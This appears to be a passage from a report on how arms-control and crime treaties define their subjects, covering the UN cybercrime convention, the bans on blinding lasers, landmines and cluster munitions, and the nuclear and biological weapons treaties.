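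A would then ask B to seize the data and hand it over. Article 40 obliges parties to give one another "the widest measure" of assistance with electronic evidence of serious crimes, but it also gives B several ways out:

- Dual criminality: B may decline because the act is not a crime under its own law.
- Essential interests: B may refuse if helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.
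- Persecution: B has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that A wants to punish the blogger for political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or a few other listed characteristics.
- Personal data: under Article 36, B need not transfer personal data if its privacy laws do not allow it.

B must give reasons for refusing. The dual criminality clause is the most convenient, because B can use it without accusing A of persecution.

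Under the clause, B "may" decline, but it can also choose to help even though the act is lawful on its own territory. Article 6 requires B to carry out the Convention consistently with its obligations under international human rights law, so B may be legally required to refuse if it has joined a treaty protecting free expression. Another party that thought B had broken this rule could in principle take the dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. But parties can opt out of that procedure, and all three states that have ratified so far have done so. The blogger's protection therefore depends mostly on B's government and courts.

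### The votes of August 2024

Several governments thought that even these safeguards went too far. GI-TOC (2024) reported in January that delegations were still divided over the articles on human rights and safeguards, although the chair had implied the draft was close to consensus. In August, Iran asked the committee to delete Article 6(2), under which nothing in the Convention may be read as "permitting suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms". It also sought deletions from Article 24, on safeguards for police powers, and from the articles on child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

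Iran and the chair first argued over who had to win the vote. General Assembly resolution 75/282 required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance when consensus failed. In the automatic transcript of the meeting, Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024), Iran suggested that whoever had proposed the disputed wording had to ask for a vote. The chair replied that a disputed paragraph stayed in unless a state formally proposed a change and won two-thirds of the vote. Iran therefore needed a two-thirds majority to remove each paragraph.

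All of Iran's proposals failed. Twenty-three states, including Russia, India, Venezuela and North Korea, voted to delete the paragraph in Article 6. The committee then approved the whole draft without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2024). Iran, Russia, Venezuela and North Korea signed the treaty in Hanoi with the paragraph still in it, and India signed eleven months later. Iran could have blocked the text on its own in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

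### Critics and supporters

Rights groups and technology companies opposed the text for almost the opposite reason. They objected mainly that it covers too many crimes and leaves the protection of human rights to each government. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now, Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology firms, took part in the final session, directly or through a joint statement. The Tech Accord called the treaty a "surveillance treaty".

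The Convention's wording supports the criticism of its safeguards. Article 24 requires police powers to respect proportionality, but it requires judicial or other independent review only "as appropriate" and in accordance with national law. The companies also worried about security researchers, who look for flaws in systems in order to report them. The Convention's provision on hacking tools protects authorised testing. For the offence of illegal access, the Convention allows states to require dishonest intent but does not oblige them to, so a researcher who tests a system without permission could be a criminal in one country and not in another. Azerbaijan has chosen to require dishonest intent.

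Supporters reply that criminals already exploit the gaps between national laws, and that police cannot wait for slow formal requests when a suspect can quickly delete evidence. Diario Libre published this argument in the Dominican Republic, along with the claim that the treaty subjects investigators to oversight, clear limits and effective remedies. The Council of Europe's *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024) called the agreement "an important achievement", even though the rival Budapest Convention is the Council's own treaty. The Biden administration supported adoption partly to keep a say in how governments would apply the treaty.

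Supporters can also point to the votes, since the 23 governments that tried to remove the human rights paragraph would have had little reason to do so if it had no practical effect. Critics, however, worry mainly about cases in which both governments are willing to cooperate against a dissident, and a right to refuse doesn't protect the dissident in those cases. Two such governments could already share evidence without the Convention, but it would give them a standing procedure and a UN treaty to cite.

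The early ratifications also weaken some of the supporters' claims. Protecting children is among the most popular reasons for the treaty, yet Qatar, the first state to ratify, declared that it would not be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Viet Nam declared that it would carry out the Convention on the basis of reciprocity and cooperation agreements with other states.

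### Why states could agree to be bound

The main reason is probably that the Convention requires governments to restrain other people. A party promises to prosecute hackers and fraudsters and to help foreign police, which most governments want to do anyway, but not to stop its own intelligence services from breaking into foreign networks. The offence of illegal access covers only access "without right", and Article 21 leaves legal defences to national law, so a government can authorise its own officers to do what it must punish in others. Another party could charge those officers but would be unlikely to get them extradited.

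If the Convention enters into force, it will create new obligations, above all for states outside the Budapest Convention. They will be less free to leave cybercrime unpunished or to ignore foreign requests for evidence. These obligations will bind states in how they deal with offenders, but will hardly restrict the state operations that the voluntary norms address.

Negotiators also had a model in the Budapest Convention, which had been in force since 2004, and prosecutors had two decades of experience with offences such as illegal access and interference with data. Russia had long objected to that treaty as a threat to its sovereignty, but the UN text follows much of the Budapest Convention's approach. Western states that had voted against starting the talks could therefore accept a result close to rules they already applied.

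Western governments opposed a mandate framed around any criminal use of ICTs, and many of them signed once the drafters had replaced it with a list of specific offences. This suggests that the definitions helped, but it is not conclusive. After these governments lost the vote in 2019, the treaty would go ahead with or without them, so they had a good reason to take part whatever the wording.

Russia and China are now trying to add offences to the Convention through a supplementary protocol. China has proposed offences that include online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information using AI, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. Russia's draft covers extremism and "historical content", and has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that use ICTs and cause substantial harm. The EU and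 Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence. The Convention's conference cannot yet consider a protocol for adoption, because the Convention must first have at least 60 parties.

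## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions: bans built on negotiated definitions

The cybercrime convention mostly obliges governments to act against criminals, whereas the treaties on blinding lasers (1995), anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) restrict governments' own armed forces. Delegations argued over each definition word by word. They negotiated the laser ban by consensus in the CCW, and the other two treaties outside the CCW after it had failed to agree on bans.

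### Blinding lasers: "specifically designed"

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that an international Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an ICRC lawyer's account of the negotiations. By the spring of 1995, a Chinese company, Norinco, was marketing a portable laser designed to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, and an American company was about to make the US Army a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

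The United States opposed a ban on blinding lasers in January 1995. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports. The Pentagon changed its position on 1 September, after a critical report from Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. It then supported negotiations to prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", but insisted that other lasers were vital to its forces. Six weeks later, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, with almost the same phrase in Article 1.

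Delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. Suppose a company designs a laser both to burn out tank sensors and to blind riflemen. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have made this laser lawful. The British preferred "primarily", so the laser's legality would have depended on which purpose mattered more. The Americans said the word covered any laser with blinding as one of its functions. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that was also hard to translate, and asked the delegations to write the American meaning into the text. They did, and Article 1 covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

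"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted this phrase so that armies could keep lasers that attack optical equipment. A laser can destroy a camera without harming anyone's eyes, but a beam aimed at binoculars passes through them and blinds the person looking. Article 3 exempts "incidental or collateral" blinding, including by lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that this cannot excuse deliberately blinding someone through binoculars, since that injury is neither. She is probably right about Article 3, but Article 1 still has a gap, because a soldier looking through binoculars is not using unenhanced vision.

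Armies could therefore keep their rangefinders, target designators, anti-sensor lasers and weapons that dazzle people only temporarily. Article 2 requires armies using lasers to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of vision that doctors cannot correct, and sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what others see at 200. A specialist told delegates that this scale measured blurred vision, as with cataracts, and did not suit laser damage to the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a number so that they could establish whether a state had broken the rule.

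Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification. The protocol prohibits only use and transfer, so a party may still build the weapon.

The narrow definition made it easier for the United States to accept the ban because it protected the lasers that American forces relied on. However, the Pentagon proposed the wording as part of a change of policy, which followed a review prompted by political pressure. The ban also required armies to give up relatively little, because none yet depended on blinding weapons. It still had practical effects. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, states rejected wording based on what a system was designed to do.

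### Landmines: one adverb

Landmines were the main subject of the same CCW review conference, and agreement was harder because many armies already relied on them. The parties adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), the conference president said that many states considered anti-personnel mines "an indispensable military asset" and probably a majority did not favour an international ban. The protocol banned mines that detectors cannot find, though states could delay compliance. It also required anti-personnel mines outside fenced and monitored areas to destroy or deactivate themselves.

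The 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one that can injure or kill people and is "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 uses the same definition without "primarily".

Suppose a company designs a tripwire mine mainly to stop light vehicles, but also to stop soldiers on foot. Under the 1996 wording, an army can say that the mine is primarily for vehicles and so avoid the stricter rules for anti-personnel mines. The mine counts as anti-personnel under the 1997 wording, because it is also designed to explode on contact with a person. A party to the Mine Ban Convention would have to destroy its stock of these mines.

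Deleting the adverb does not settle every case. The company might say that it designed the wire only for vehicles, even though anyone walking down the road could trip it. Some governments would go by the designer's purpose and call this an anti-vehicle mine, while campaigners against landmines go by the effect and call it an anti-personnel mine. The word "designed" gives some support to both readings, since an engineer who chooses a tripwire knows that people can trip over it.

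The definition also had to deal with anti-handling devices, which make a mine explode when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Armies fit them to anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the mines. Because a person sets off the device, a ban on mines that people can detonate might have covered these anti-tank mines too.

In 1996 Germany read out a statement for itself and 19 other states, including the United States, Britain and Canada. They understood the word "primarily" to clarify that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. Austria made the same declaration when it joined the protocol in 1998, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. But the word could cover much more than that, as the tripwire mine shows, and neither Russia nor China joined the German statement.

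The Mine Ban Convention includes an exception in its definition of anti-personnel mines. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles "as opposed to a person" do not count as anti-personnel mines merely because they have anti-handling devices. The convention defines such a device as one that activates when someone tampers with the mine or otherwise "intentionally" disturbs it. The exception therefore covers a device that explodes when a soldier lifts the mine, but not one so sensitive that it explodes when a farmer accidentally brushes against the mine.

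### The Ottawa process

UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* attributes the Mine Ban Convention to the CCW parties' failure to reach consensus on a total ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign such a ban.

The United States also said it wanted a ban but preferred to negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. A U.S. Senate report describes an American resolution of November 1996 that urged states to pursue a binding agreement as soon as possible. The General Assembly adopted the resolution with no votes against, but the Conference on Disarmament never produced a treaty.

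At the final Ottawa process negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exemption for Korea and for a definition that would let it keep the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the other governments did not need American agreement. They refused both requests, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

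According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 states signed the convention on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and gives parties four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. Because it forbids reservations, a government cannot narrow the definition for itself when it ratifies.

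### Cluster munitions: five tests

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions do not explode on landing and can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines the weapon broadly, as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes some munitions by function, such as those that release smoke or flares and those designed only for air defence.

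A further exclusion covers explosive weapons that meet five conditions. The table applies these conditions to two hypothetical artillery shells, one carrying two six-kilogram submunitions that are each designed to detect a tank, and the other carrying 49 small bomblets with mechanical self-destruct fuzes.

| Condition | Shell with two tank-seeking submunitions | Shell with 49 bomblets |
|---|---|---|
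| Fewer than ten submunitions | Meets it | Fails |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Meets it | Fails |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | Meets it | Fails |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Meets it, if fitted | Fails, because the fuze is mechanical |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Meets it, if fitted | Fails |

A weapon must meet every condition to be exempt from the ban. A bomb with forty tank-seeking submunitions would be prohibited for their number alone, even if all forty worked perfectly.

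The first three conditions are meant to stop an army from saturating an area with explosives. The last two deal with submunitions that do not explode as intended. A self-destruction mechanism blows up a submunition that has missed its target. If that fails, a self-deactivating feature makes the submunition inert when a necessary component, such as a battery, runs out.

Most of the conditions are also easy to check. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions and see whether they have the required electronics. A limit on the failure rate would have been harder to apply, because failure rates in combat can differ greatly from those in a manufacturer's tests.

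### From asking for exceptions to proving them

Many of the governments that later banned cluster munitions had defended them before the talks. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* describes how dozens of states changed their positions between 2006 and 2008. In the CCW, supporters of restrictions had to persuade every government that a weapon caused enough harm to justify a rule, and they made little progress in five years, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Norway began a separate process in November 2006.

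Belgium had already banned cluster munitions by national law, despite resentment from NATO allies (Garcia 2012, *Banning Evil*). The ban made it harder for other governments to call the weapon indispensable.

In the Oslo talks, delegations began with a broad prohibition. A government that wanted to keep a weapon then had to explain why the weapon did not cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. Dunworth (2020) argues in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?* that the definition in effect reversed the burden of proof.

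States asked for several exemptions, including for submunitions with self-destruct fuzes. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging these states to show conclusively that a specific weapon was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians. It also cites research by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian mine-clearance organisation, which found that about 10% of submunitions failed to explode on impact and that 25% of those with self-destruct mechanisms did not work as intended. These findings help explain why the final definition does not exempt submunitions just for having a self-destruct mechanism.

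Britain came to the final conference in Dublin hoping to keep two types of cluster munition but gave up both during the talks. It accepted a stricter definition than it had wanted, the reverse of what happened with the United States and blinding lasers. The burden of proof probably helped, because British officials had to defend particular weapons in public, but so did political pressure at home.

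States adopted the convention on 30 May 2008, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December, according to *Cluster Munitions and International Humanitarian Law* (2009). Article 21, a concession to allies of the United States, lets parties join military operations with states outside the treaty, though they may not use cluster munitions themselves.

### The rival protocol of 2011

The United States continued to negotiate a weaker protocol in the CCW. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* noted that the mandate for those talks would expire at the end of 2011. Supporters hoped that a protocol restricting only some types of cluster munitions would bind the countries with large stockpiles that had stayed out of the Oslo talks, such as China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

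The draft protocol considered at the review conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones with certain safeguards, and could have delayed some of the restrictions for up to twelve years. The United States argued that the ban would immediately cover millions of munitions. About fifty states, many of them parties to the Oslo treaty, replied that the draft would give legal approval to weapons they had just prohibited. They refused to agree, and the protocol failed.

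Here, supporters of a stronger ban used the consensus rule to block a weaker one. As a result, states outside the Oslo treaty remained free to use even their oldest cluster munitions. The draft's benefit was uncertain, because armies would soon have had to replace many munitions that were already more than thirty years old. But a binding protocol would have prevented states from using them before then.

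### Who joined, and what changed

| Text | Central wording | Main rule | China, Russia and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV, 1995 | "Specifically designed" to blind | No use or transfer | All joined |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | "Primarily designed" for people to set off | Limits on use and transfer | All joined |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | "Designed" for people to set off | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | None joined |
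| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Broad definition, with exclusions | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | None joined |

The treaties made outside the CCW produced stronger rules, but major military powers have not joined them. According to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, the 35 states outside the Mine Ban Convention include India, Israel, North Korea and Syria.

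The best evidence for the treaties' effect is the destruction of weapons. According to the campaigners' *Landmine Monitor 2026*, cited by Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, reports that 42 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed their declared stocks. Some of these weapons were probably obsolete, but destroying them cost money and removed an option the armed forces would otherwise have kept.

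Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since states adopted it in 2008. However, the states most likely to use these weapons mostly did not join. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a party, all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

Supporters also argue that the treaties stigmatized the weapons even among states that did not join. Israel's statement in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them gave this argument some support, although stigma may not have been the reason. Stigma did not prevent a return to production, however. The National (2026) reports new Israeli manufacturing, and Handicap International (2026) describes a three-year contract, dating from September 2025, to supply the United States.

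The evidence on landmines is similar. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on their use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the Monitor's finding that American forces may have used anti-vehicle mines from the GATOR system in Iran in March 2026. GATOR combines anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, and the United States had tried to protect such mixed systems in the 1997 talks. The finding concerns only GATOR's anti-vehicle mines, which the convention does not prohibit.

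A party has also broken the Mine Ban Convention. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, but the treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". A state that withdraws during a war remains bound until the conflict ends. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Landminen* reports that other parties rejected the suspension. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the Monitor found Ukraine was using and producing mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped from drones.

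### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Five states then became the first to leave the Mine Ban Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026, and Poland on 20 February 2026.

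The five governments cited the security situation in their region, above all the threat from Russia. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, a Ukrainian news report, Polish officials argue that it is dangerous to follow humanitarian restrictions that Russia ignores. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. If she is right, Ukraine broke the treaty on a large scale well before claiming to have suspended it.

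Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. These plans would partly reverse the destruction of stocks that supporters regard as the treaty's main success. The governments knew what the treaty prohibited and decided they needed it, and they did not blame an unclear definition in their public explanations.

Other parties have responded unevenly. Forty-seven countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. By contrast, a working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference described an unnamed state as "exercising its national sovereignty" (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). A campaigner said the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Convention and warned of a "domino effect"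 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025).

Neither treaty is close to collapse. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Convention in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026 despite an ongoing conflict. The treaty has 162 parties, down from 166 before the withdrawals. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 parties, after Vanuatu joined in September 2025.

### Are bans without the main holders worth having?

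Critics say that such treaties disarm the states that obey them and leave their likely enemies free to use the banned weapons. The Heritage Foundation also argued that the United States should stay out of the treaty banning cluster munitions because they remained useful in war and armies could use them responsibly under existing law. The withdrawals support part of this criticism, since Finland and Poland gave up landmines while Russia kept them, and changed their minds when war seemed more likely.

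The casualty figures are also awkward for supporters. The Monitor recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, just over half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which are both outside the Mine Ban Convention.

Supporters reply that a total ban including Russia and the United States was never realistic. The realistic alternatives were the amended protocol of 1996, which let armies keep most of their mines, and a 2011 draft that would have allowed newer cluster munitions. Waiting for those states would have left millions of mines in other countries' stockpiles. Parties have also cleared land and helped survivors, which is beneficial even if the major powers never join.

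The supporters' argument is more convincing about what the treaties did for their members than about the largest arsenals. Some governments and campaigners now want to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW in the same way. They could probably get a broader definition and a firmer prohibition outside it, but the landmine and cluster munition treaties give them little reason to expect the main military powers to follow.

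## Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and terrorism: binding rules without a full definition

The treaties on lasers, mines and cluster munitions define the weapons they cover, but a binding rule does not always require a full definition. The two main global treaties on nuclear weapons do not define the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins according to a state's purpose in holding them. In 2001 the UN Security Council ordered every state to make terrorism a serious crime without defining it.

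### Nuclear weapons: defining the state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states and for all other parties. Article I, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", or control over them, to anyone. Article II bars all other parties from making or acquiring them. The treaty does not define either the weapons or the devices.

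The Non-Proliferation Treaty does define a nuclear-weapon state. Article IX, as printed in English in the East German official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969), gives this status to a state that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and the date ensured that no other state could. India exploded a device in 1974, but it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out. The negotiators needed to define this status exactly because it decided whether a state could keep a nuclear arsenal.

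States could leave nuclear weapons undefined because nobody doubted what they were. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*, states have a settled understanding of the term as an explosive device whose effects come mainly from nuclear chain reactions, built into something that can deliver it, such as a missile or a bomb. By 1968 only five states had openly built and tested one. Every such device also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants could produce. No army had ordinary equipment that might count as a nuclear weapon, the way a rangefinder might have counted as a blinding laser.

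Inspectors do not need a definition of a nuclear weapon either, largely because they can use a numerical threshold for nuclear material instead. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

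The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans the weapons for all its parties and again does not define them. At its adoption, 122 states voted in favour, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to a briefing from Old Dominion University. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted. By September 2025, 74 states had ratified the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they never intended to join because the ban was incompatible with their policy of nuclear deterrence, an objection that a definition would not have resolved.

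Governments do argue about other words in these treaties. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in several NATO countries, whose pilots train to drop them. It has maintained since the 1960s that this involves no transfer of weapons or control unless the allies decide to go to war, at which point the NPT would no longer apply. Critics consider the arrangement a breach of Article I. The 2017 treaty explicitly prohibits parties from allowing "any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

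The verb "develop" in the 2017 treaty is also open to argument. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which campaigners publish, takes it to cover computer modelling of weapons and tests that stop short of a chain reaction. On its reading, a guidance system that fits both nuclear and conventional missiles is unlawful only if the maker intends it for nuclear ones. Iran's long dispute with Western governments has likewise been about why it enriched uranium, not about what a nuclear weapon is.

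### Tlatelolco: a definition that caused a dispute

Latin American states did define nuclear weapons in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Article 5, in the IAEA's text of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, covers any device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics suited to use in war. A rocket that carries the device is not part of the weapon if the two can be separated.

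Engineers at the time hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article 18 allows explosions for peaceful purposes under certain conditions, according to ECOLEX's summary, *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. But a device built to excavate a harbour could also destroy a city. Argentina and Brazil maintained that the treaty let them carry out such explosions, even with devices similar to those used in weapons. The United States replied that the technology was the same in both cases, so Article 5 had to cover every nuclear explosive device. Argentina and Brazil gave up their claim only in 1991, when they agreed that no technical distinction was then possible.

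This argument fails under the NPT, whose undefined phrase "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" covers the harbour device whatever its purpose. The NPT's broader, undefined wording was therefore more useful than the Tlatelolco treaty's definition. Still, the definition did the Tlatelolco treaty no lasting harm. All 33 states of the region have ratified the treaty, and it became the model for later nuclear-weapon-free zones, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

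### Biological weapons: a ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has 189 parties, the figure given by Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Article I contains the ban, and each phrase in it adds something to the scope:

| Wording of Article I | Effect |
|---|---|
| "never in any circumstances" | The ban applies in peace and in every kind of war. |
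| "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | The ban covers the steps that lead to a weapon. It does not mention research, or use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol already forbade in war. |
| agents, or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" | A toxin made in a factory counts in the same way as one from a plant. |
| "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes | The purpose decides whether a state may hold an agent, and the kind and amount are evidence of the purpose. |
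| "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | States may make vaccines and test masks and detectors. |
| weapons, equipment or means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" | The ban covers bombs and sprayers as well as their contents. |

The phrase on types and quantities is called the general purpose criterion. Because of it, states do not have to amend the treaty when biologists discover or create something new. At a meeting of the parties in August 2026, the chair pointed to recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A list drawn up in 1972 would not have included such viruses, but Article I covers them as soon as someone makes them.

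The disadvantage is that an inspector cannot tell from the agent alone whether a state is breaking the rule. A laboratory may lawfully grow a few grams of the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine, but several tonnes would have no peaceful explanation. Between these amounts, the same culture may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, depending on what each government plans to do with it. A laboratory that grows only a harmless vaccine strain could also switch to a lethal one within weeks.

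Defensive work raises a similar problem. American newspapers revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it would spread an agent. The US government said the work was defensive and therefore lawful. Some arms control experts disagreed, because the part of Article I on weapons and delivery has no exception for protective purposes. The dispute was over whether a copy built for testing is "designed" for hostile use.

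### The Soviet programme and the search for verification

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. Soon after signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin's government admitted the truth only in 1992.

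A more precise definition would probably not have stopped this programme. Its managers were filling weapons with anthrax and smallpox, which nobody thought lawful, and hiding the work. They were not relying on an unusual reading of "protective". But the criterion made the work easier to hide, because the managers of a plant that can make vaccines or pesticides can give an innocent explanation for most of its equipment. The convention also gave other governments no right to inspect. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

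In the 1990s the parties tried to add a verification protocol and returned to the question of definitions. A working paper of the 1994 BWC Special Conference listed the identity, types and quantities of agents among the technical questions still open. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which then negotiated the protocol, had a facilitator for "Definitions of Terms and Objective Criteria", Ali Mohammadi of Iran, according to one of its records. The group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) still had the title of the definitions article and the lists of agents in square brackets.

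Russia and Western governments disagreed over definitions and threshold quantities, each with a reasonable argument. Russia wanted them so that inspectors would have something objective to check, while Western governments feared that any amount below the threshold, or any agent missing from the list, would then seem lawful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids this choice. It defines chemical weapons by purpose, much as the BWC defines biological ones, and has separate lists of chemicals that determine what factories must declare and what inspectors visit. A poison that is not on the lists is still unlawful if a state holds it as a weapon. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that the parties had declared. The general purpose criterion is therefore compatible with verification. Biological weapons are harder to verify, because a laboratory can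 grow a large amount of bacteria from a vial, while a chemical arsenal has to be made and stored in bulk.

By 2001 the chair of the BWC talks had produced a compromise text that removed most of the brackets. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. Because the United States objected to the inspections, better definitions alone would probably not have saved the protocol.

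### The compliance talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second group to develop measures on compliance and verification. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site inspections, and ways to investigate an alleged breach quickly.

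The December 2025 session ended without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. In February 2026 delegations still disagreed on whether all verification measures had to be legally binding or only some of them, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). The United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" again in August.

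Delegations made progress on what the new group should discuss. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, a Dutch facilitator ended one disagreement by copying the structure of Article I, which lists prohibited activities, then agents and toxins with their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Every delegation had already accepted this wording from 1972, so they could agree to it again. However, it does not specify which quantities should arouse suspicion.

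CBW Events reported that delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. This overstates their progress, because the remaining passages are the most disputed and no state has to stand by the agreed passages if the report as a whole fails. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would only start a new round of talks, whose results would normally go to the review conference due in 2032.

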